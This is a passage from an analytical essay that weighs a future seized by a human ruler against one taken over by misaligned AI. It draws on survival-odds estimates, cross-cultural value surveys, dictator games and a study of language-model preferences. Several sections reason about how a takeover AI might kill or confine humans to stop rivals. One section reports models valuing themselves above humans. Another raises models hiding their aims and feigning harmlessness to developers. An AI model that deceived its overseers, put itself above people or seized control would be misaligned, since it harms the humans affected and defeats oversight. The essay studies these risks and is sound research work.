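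Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do "literally evil things" out of sadism or revenge. A commenter on his note listed many other human motives for hurting people, including envy, religious dogma, ritual, deterrence, the defence of a hierarchy and the belief that suffering gives life meaning. The commenter also claimed that most humans have a lasting goal of causing or upholding some kind of suffering. They gave no evidence for this, and it's hard to reconcile with how hard most people try to avoid hurting anyone they meet. But the list does show that a ruler can be cruel without being a sadist. Forethought gives excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which a ruler would probably call justice, as an example of a goal that many people might share and pursue together.

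Davidson's reply, that people with secure power and plenty of everything have less reason to mistreat others, applies to only some of these motives well. A dictator who tortures prisoners to frighten rivals can stop once there are no rivals, and one who steals can stop once there is nothing left to gain. But a ruler driven by revenge, sadism or a belief in holy punishment wants the victims to suffer. Secure power gives that ruler no reason to stop, and it removes the fear of retaliation that may have been a restraint.

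How bad the result is also depends on whether the ruler's desire for cruelty can be satisfied. A ruler with a grudge against a thousand people could punish all of them on one island and leave billions of galaxies to happy civilisations. An evaluator who cared mainly about total value would still rate that future highly. But an ideology that calls for as many sinners as possible to suffer for as long as possible has no such limit. The evaluator should fear a ruler with this ideology most, because that ruler would use the available resources to cause suffering.

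An AI that is indifferent to suffering might still cause it, so the outcome wouldn't necessarily have zero value. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes an AI that runs vast numbers of small programs to do its work. Some might resemble the pain processes in human brains closely enough to suffer, and the AI would have no reason to care. The same essay gives a rough 70% chance that human or post-human space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate ignores happiness, so it isn't the probability that such a future would be worse than nothing. But on this estimate, an evaluator who cares mostly about suffering can't treat human control as the safe option.

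Being closer to human values can also make an AI more harmful. One commenter on Davidson's note expected the most alien values to lead to extinction, but thought partly aligned values could lead to something worse. An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to keep them alive, whereas one with a distorted interest in them might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. Another commenter imagined an AI that had learned to be "nice" and concluded that humans should be kept somewhere secure and drugged into eternal bliss.

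Good values may also be of little use if the ruler makes terrible mistakes. Davidson, who gives this point a lot of weight, expects an AI capable of seizing power to avoid very damaging errors that a human might make, such as mishandling threats, though a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Threats are a particular problem for a ruler with human feelings. A distant civilisation could threaten to torture people until a compassionate ruler gave in, but the same threat wouldn't work on an AI that didn't care about those people.

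### Personal and impersonal stakes

So far the evaluator has been judging the future as a whole, but most people also have a personal stake in it. They want to survive, and they want their families and humanity to survive too. Impersonal stakes concern everything else, chiefly what happens to distant galaxies over billions of years. An agent can do well on one kind of stake and badly on the other, because keeping today's people alive takes hardly any of the future's resources.

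A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrated this with an imaginary AI. The AI assigns a value of −1 to killing a living human, 10 to giving humans a star, and 1,000 to using a star itself. Killing all 8 billion people would be as bad for it as losing 8 million stars, so it would slow its expansion considerably to spare them but never give them a star. An evaluator who cared only about survival would be fairly content with this AI, while one who cared only about the galaxies would get almost nothing.

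### Whether people would survive

Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die, on average, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. It calls the subject very speculative. It counts rewiring people's brains against their will as death, but not copying their minds into computers with their consent.

The largest of the estimate's three parts is the danger from industry, since an AI that expanded as fast as it could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. Sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AI would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very faint wish to keep people alive might be enough. Redwood Research puts the chance of at least a faint wish at about 85%, either because the AI itself cares a little or because others, such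 as aliens it meets later, would reward it for sparing people. There is perhaps a 20% chance that a faint wish wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, might never get round to such a minor priority, or might be racing against other AIs (which doesn't apply if a single AI has all the power).

Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a faint wish exists and is enough. After allowing for AIs that care more strongly or don't want to expand quickly, Redwood Research puts the chance of extinction from industry at 15%. A small chance that the AI actively wants people dead adds about 4%, and killing during the takeover itself adds about 5%, which brings the total chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of all people.

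Nearly all of this argument depends on the 85% figure. The reader who invented the AI with the stars put it at 10–15% at most. The reader thought it would be very hard to make an AI keep caring about humans once it became superintelligent, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. If such an AI did keep some trace of concern for people, the reader expected it to be satisfied with crude simulated humans saying "amazing work" all day. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that a faint wish saves people from about 70% to 12%.

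*But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason to expect deaths even if sparing people takes few resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them sounds much easier than watching them all closely enough to stop them. A reader agreed in a comment that billions of deaths were reasonably likely, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. The argument about rivals is most worrying while an AI is still taking over, since watching people might take very few of its resources once its power is secure. A human ruler would face the same potential rivals and might reason in the same way.

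People's chances under a human ruler are uncertain too. A commenter on Davidson's note argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this, because conquerors had practical reasons to get along with at least some people, and even Hitler needed helpers. This commenter found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred, including AIs.

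The same commenter thought that even if Hitler had kept a large population alive, they would have had so little power compared with him that the outcome would not have been much better than extinction. The first commenter strongly disagreed, because survivors might one day build something better. Someone else pointed out that even a tyrant such as Stalin would grow old, and his heirs might be kinder. But a ruler with superintelligent AI might never grow old, and could make assassination almost impossible. If the ruler's power does last, survivors can only hope that the ruler will change.

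### A break-even example

Now suppose an evaluator puts 70% of the weight on people surviving and 30% on the distant future, and scores each from 0 to 1. The ruler delivers 0.8 on survival and 0.1 on the distant future. The AI delivers 0.5 and 0.02. The totals are

ruler: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

AI: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.356.

The ruler is clearly better so far. But suppose there is a chance *p* that the ruler turns out to be hostile and creates a future worth −10 overall. The two are equal when

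(1 − *p*) × 0.59 − 10*p* = 0.356,

which gives *p* = 0.234/10.59, or about 2.2%. If more than about one ruler in 45 would create such a future, this evaluator should prefer the AI.

The threshold depends on how bad the hostile future would be and on what the evaluator cares about.

| Evaluator's weights | Hostile future worth −1 | Worth −10 | Worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on survival | 16.7% | 2.8% | 0.30% |
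| 70% survival, 30% distant future | 14.7% | 2.2% | 0.23% |
| All on the distant future | 7.3% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

In this example, the evaluator who cares only about the distant future should be the quickest to stop favoring the human ruler. The ruler's score for the distant future is five times the AI's, but both scores are so low that they differ by only 0.08, and even a small chance of something terrible under the ruler cancels that advantage.

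The AI might also create a terrible future. If it had a 1% chance of producing one worth −10, the threshold for the ruler in the 70–30 case would rise from 2.2% to about 3.2%. A risk that both agents share mostly cancels out, so the evaluator has to estimate how much more likely the human is to be hostile than the AI.

Survival scores also differ from person to person. An evaluator from a group the ruler despised might put their own side's survival at 0.4 instead of 0.8. The ruler's total would then be 0.31, below the AI's 0.356, even if the ruler did not want to torment anybody.

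## Measured differences among people, and between people and AI systems

Comparing the stranger with the AI requires knowing how much people's values vary and how far an AI's values are from human values. Psychologists and economists have asked hundreds of thousands of people what they value, and AI researchers have asked language models similar questions. None of these studies covers a person with absolute power over the future or an AI that has taken it, so applying the results to either requires a lot of extrapolation.

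### How similarly nations rank their values

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 nations rank ten kinds of value. Respondents rated several dozen specific values, such as honesty, equality and wealth, as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale ran from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The samples from 13 nations were representative or nearly so. Schwartz and Bardi also used ratings from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 college students in 54.

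Benevolence, which covers being helpful, honest, forgiving and loyal, ranked first in all three sets of samples (representative, teacher and student). Self-direction and universalism, a concern for justice and equality that extends to outsiders, came next. Power, which includes wealth, came last. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other samples. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, where 1 is perfect agreement.

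The African samples agreed less with the rest, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. People in the black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Some of this gap may come from unreliable answers, because rating abstract words on a numerical scale is an odd task for many people. But the African samples agreed closely with one another, so Schwartz and Bardi think they reflect a real difference in how people rank values.

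These correlations compare the averages of large groups, but the stranger is one person, and averaging hides individual differences. Suppose each person's ratings are the sum of a shared profile, with a variance of 1 across values, and personal quirks, with a variance of 9. The ratings of two people then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. In the average of 200 people, the variance of the quirks falls to 9/200, or 0.045, so two such averages have a correlation of 1/1.045, or 0.96. Real people probably agree much more than this, but a correlation of 0.9 between national averages doesn't prove it.

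The survey's rating scale is more informative about individuals. Schwartz and Bardi included only one point below zero because people generally rate values between somewhat and very important. If most people give at least some weight to every kind of value, few strangers would omit a component of what the evaluator cares about. Such an omission is the most damaging kind of difference when goods complement one another.

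The top ranking of benevolence offers only limited reassurance about how a ruler would treat strangers. Schwartz and Bardi explain that benevolence supports good relations within the family and other close groups, while universalism matters mainly for people outside them. The evaluator and nearly everyone else are strangers to the ruler, so their treatment depends more on the ruler's universalism. They add that universalism might even threaten a group's solidarity when it is in conflict with another group. A ruler who took power in such a conflict could be deeply loyal to their own group and still treat most of humanity badly.

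They also tentatively suggest that the rankings are so similar because every society needs its members to cooperate, do productive work and get some satisfaction for themselves, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage values that serve these ends. Once people have internalised these values, the group no longer has to watch them constantly, so a ruler might keep the values too. But a ruler raising successors would have little reason to teach them values whose purpose was to help people live as equals.

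### Differences between and within countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the variation in the traits it measured lies within countries rather than between them. This is relevant because a person who imagines a frightening stranger may imagine someone from a distant culture. The survey, part of a 2012 Gallup poll, covered 80,000 people in 76 countries, with a median of 1,000 people per country. Together these countries contain about 90% of the world's population.

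| Trait | What people answered questions about | Share of variation that lies between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Choosing between money today and more money in a year | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate, and their willingness to give to good causes | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | Their thank-you gift to a helpful stranger, and their willingness to return favours | 12.0% |
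| Risk taking | Choosing between a gamble and a sure payment, and their general willingness to take risks | 9.0% |
| Trust | Whether other people have only the best intentions | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | Their willingness to take revenge and to punish unfair behaviour | 7.0% |

The evaluator would therefore learn little about a ruler's altruism from the ruler's nationality. If 12.3% of the variation lies between countries, two people from the same country typically differ about 94% as much as two people drawn from the whole world (√(1 − 0.123) ≈ 0.94).

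Falk and colleagues warn that some of the variation within countries may be measurement error, since people answer the same question differently on different days. Under a very conservative assumption about this error, the share of variation that lies between countries would be about three times as large. A compatriot would then be about 21% closer in altruism, but most of the variation would still lie within countries.

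The results for revenge matter most for the danger that a ruler is hostile. Across countries, the correlation between altruism and vengefulness is −0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This comparison of national averages can't show how often the two traits occur in one person, but it undermines the assumption that a population of generous people would supply forgiving rulers. Countries whose people are more willing to take revenge also have armed conflicts more often, though the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

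These percentages describe how human variation is divided up, not how large it is compared with the distance to an AI. Falk and colleagues rescaled every trait to have a standard deviation of 1 across all respondents, so the rescaled numbers would look the same even if the most and least altruistic people on Earth had differed only slightly.

### Measuring the distance between cultures

National averages can also mislead about the range of people who might become a country's rulers. Two countries could both average 5 out of 10 on willingness to punish wrongdoers, even if everyone in the first answers 5 while half the people in the second answer 0 and half answer 10. An evaluator who feared cruel rulers would much prefer a ruler from the first country.

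Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, criticise older measures of culture for ignoring this. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on a well-known scale of individualism, and they look similar on most of the related scales too, but Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values. Muthukrishna and colleagues instead borrow a measure from population genetics called the fixation index, which compares whole distributions of answers. For each survey question, it is

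(*H*ₜ − *H*₉) / *H*ₜ,

where *H*ₜ is how often two people drawn from both populations combined give different answers, and *H*₉ is how often two people from the same population do.

For example, suppose 30% of one population and 70% of another population of the same size answer yes to a question. Two people from the combined population disagree 50% of the time, and two people from the same population disagree 42% of the time. The index is (0.50 − 0.42)/0.50, or 0.16. The majorities hold opposite views, but the distance between the populations is small on a scale from 0 to 1 because each population contains many people who agree with the other's majority.

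Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the index to World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. They averaged it over many questions and found that the distances predict various psychological differences between nations. They also found that regions of the United States are relatively similar to one another, a reason to be careful about extending American results to everyone else.

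On the genetic version of the index, Hong Kong is about 40 times as far from Great Britain as it is from China, but Muthukrishna and colleagues describe it as culturally similar to both because Britain ruled it for more than a century. People can therefore acquire another society's norms without sharing much recent ancestry with it, and an AI that learns from human writing might do something similar. But the genetic differences in this example are small, and the residents of Hong Kong already had human brains and feelings when they encountered British institutions, so it doesn't show that culture can supply the emotional machinery that Yudkowsky says all humans share.

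The choice of questions also affects how different people look. Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately selected values, beliefs and behaviours that people can learn from their culture. Researchers measuring cultural differences might ask whether order or free speech should take priority, but they have no reason to ask whether a world with people in it is better than one full of paperclips, because nearly everyone would give the same answer. A paperclipper would not. Surveys that omit such questions can therefore make human disagreements look larger than they are relative to the differences between humans and alien minds.

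### How people behave in dictator games

In a dictator game, an experiment used by economists, one player receives a small sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing. Engel (2011) combined the results of many such experiments in *Dictator games*. According to Falk and colleagues, the players came from 35 countries and most were students.

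Engel and Falk's team reached different conclusions about who is most generous. Engel found that older people gave more, and found no difference between men and women. In the Falk team's survey of 76 countries, women were more altruistic than men by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and age made no clear difference. Engel analysed gifts in experiments, while Falk's team analysed answers about hypothetical gifts, and the participants differed too. An evaluator predicting a ruler's generosity from age or sex would get different answers from the two studies.

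Zhang and Ortmann (2014) checked Engel's analysis and found it robust with one important exception. In some versions of the game, the player can also take money from the other person. Engel had found that this option had no statistically significant effect on giving, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it reduces giving by a statistically and economically significant amount.

Suppose a player has £10 and the other person has £5. In the ordinary game, keeping the £10 is the meanest thing the player can do, so someone who wants to seem decent may give £1. If the player can also take the other person's £5, keeping the £10 looks restrained. This is one possible explanation of the result, and it suggests that some giving in the ordinary game depends on how a choice looks next to the alternatives rather than on a steady concern for the other person.

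A ruler with absolute power can always take what others own, so the ordinary dictator game probably overstates how much a typical person would give away in that position. But even a small share could be valuable, since 1% of 20 billion galaxies is 200 million galaxies. No experimenter can offer stakes like these, so the games don't show whether people who already have far more than they can use would give a larger share.

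The games also don't measure what players would do with their power over many years. Each game lasts a few minutes, after which the players again answer to laws and neighbours, and the most harm they can do is deny someone a small gift or take a little of their money.

### What language models say they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between possible states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". For each pair they tested, the model had to answer only A or B to show which it would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, because a model might favour whichever option comes first. A model that always answered A would choose each description half the time, so it would count as indifferent.

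There are 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues used a procedure that picked the most informative ones. They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. If outcome *x* has average utility *μₓ* and variance *σₓ*², and likewise for *y*, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

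where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, for example, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If a single set of averages and variances predicts most of the choices, the preferences are coherent.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. They were more decisive, and they rarely preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense and do more than repeat opinions from their training text.

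A ranking can be coherent without being a human one. Neither a perfect paperclip maximiser nor Street's consistent Caligula would have circular preferences. This part of the study bears on whether a language model has stable preferences, which it must have before we can ask how far its values are from a person's. It doesn't measure that distance.

The content of the preferences is more relevant. Mazeika and colleagues report problematic and "often shocking" values in models that developers had trained to be good assistants. In some cases, the models valued themselves above humans. Some were "anti-aligned" with specific individuals, which presumably means they preferred outcomes that were bad for those people.

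This is evidence against Davidson's expectation that training will make AIs nicer than people, though it concerns only some of the models' values. Preferring oneself to others is also very human, so a model that does so could still have values within the human range. The preferences against particular people are more worrying, because they resemble the grudges that could lead a human ruler to create a future worse than an empty universe.

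Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences by training it to match the values of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who deliberate together. The training reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it hadn't covered. This result supports Davidson's view that developers can deliberately improve an AI's values, at least the ones it expresses. It gives less reason for hope about an AI that training has failed to align.

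### Putting a person and a model on one scale

A researcher could ask people and language models to choose between the same 500 outcomes and compare their rankings. By this measure, the AI might be closer to the evaluator than a random stranger is, for a purely statistical reason. In the earlier example, where personal quirks vary nine times as much as the shared profile, the correlation between two people is only 0.1. A model that had learned the shared profile exactly, with no quirks of its own, would have a correlation of 1/√10, or 0.32, with each of them.

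The AI would lose this advantage if its errors varied as much as a typical person's quirks. It might also learn the wrong average. A model trained mainly on text from a few rich countries would learn its writers' profile, which could be a poor match for an evaluator from Uganda. Still, the example supports Grace's suggestion that learning from many people could make an AI's values more accurate than those of any one person.

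Correlations don't yield a retained share, however. Adding 5 to every average utility in Mazeika and colleagues' formula doesn't change the predicted choices, and neither does doubling all the averages and standard deviations together. The fitted utilities have no natural zero and no common unit, so a person's utility of 2 can't be compared directly with a model's. To put both on the scale used for retained shares, the researcher would have to include an empty universe among the outcomes and offer gambles between it and a very good future. Each agent's answers would then show how much better than an empty universe it considers the futures in between.

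The cultural distance index would be even harder to use for this purpose, because it compares populations. Suppose half of all people answer yes to some question and one agent answers yes every time. If the agent's repeated answers count as a population of equal size, the index is (0.375 − 0.25)/0.375, or 0.33. The result is the same whether the agent is a language model or an ordinary person who holds a common opinion and never changes it, so much of the apparent distance comes from the agent's consistency.

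Averaging over questions creates a different problem because it gives every question equal weight. Two agents who agree completely on 99 questions and disagree as much as possible on the hundredth have an average distance of only 0.01. But the evaluator would hardly care about the other 99 if the hundredth question were whether heretics should suffer forever.

### From answers to actions

Some evidence suggests that people's survey answers about their values predict their behaviour, although people can say they value kindness without acting kindly. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies in about 20 countries and territories that link how people rate values to how they vote, what they buy and whether they cooperate. Studies in Finland and Israel found that people who want to make a good impression don't rate values as more important than others do. Falk and colleagues chose their questions by testing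 which ones best predicted choices in experiments with real rewards. In almost every country they surveyed, people who gave more altruistic answers were also more likely to report donating, volunteering and helping strangers.

The link is less certain for a ruler, because the people in all these studies lived among others who could reward or punish them.

A language model's answers are harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, and a model faces no consequences for answering A or B. A model that can hide its aims could give whichever answers its developers wanted to see. The answers in which a model valued itself above people are slightly reassuring, because an AI pretending to be harmless would probably not give them. But a more capable system's answers might look kinder just because it was better at pretending.

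All these studies also measure present values, not what someone would want after reflection. Edmund would answer a survey as a zealot, and Clara and Hugh would give almost identical answers.

### From ordinary choices to a ruler's choices

The people in these surveys judged familiar things, such as returning a favour or waiting a year for a payment. The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used cover a wider range, but they are short descriptions that the researchers wrote. A ruler with superintelligent advisers would choose among futures that nobody has yet described. Anna and Ben, the hedonists who disagreed only about hedonium, would give the same answer to every question in these studies.

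Asking people and AI models whether they would want more unusual futures, such as a galaxy of blissful, motionless minds, would help only a little. A person's answer might be a first impression of an unfamiliar phrase, and a model's might be a guess about what a helpful assistant ought to say.

Surveys are also bad at measuring rare kinds of people. In the earlier break-even example, an evaluator who cared only about the distant future, and who thought a hostile ruler's future would be worth −100, should have preferred the AI if just 0.08% of rulers were hostile. If such people were equally common in the general population, a survey of 80,000 would include about 64 of them. If 1% of everyone else looked hostile because they answered carelessly, that would add about 800 people, and only about 7% of those who looked hostile would really be hostile. A survey this size could therefore be nearly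 useless for estimating such a risk, even if it estimated average altruism well.

A random sample of the public also doesn't represent rulers, who aren't chosen at random. The average person ranks power last among their values, but someone who has seized control of the whole future probably ranks it much higher. Falk and colleagues' respondents may include someone who would attempt this given the chance, but no question in the survey would identify them.

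The language models were also unrepresentative of an AI that could seize control of the future, since all were available by early 2025 and none had that ability. If coherence continues to increase with capability, such an AI would probably have more consistent preferences than any of these models, and so fewer conflicting preferences to keep it from making extreme choices.
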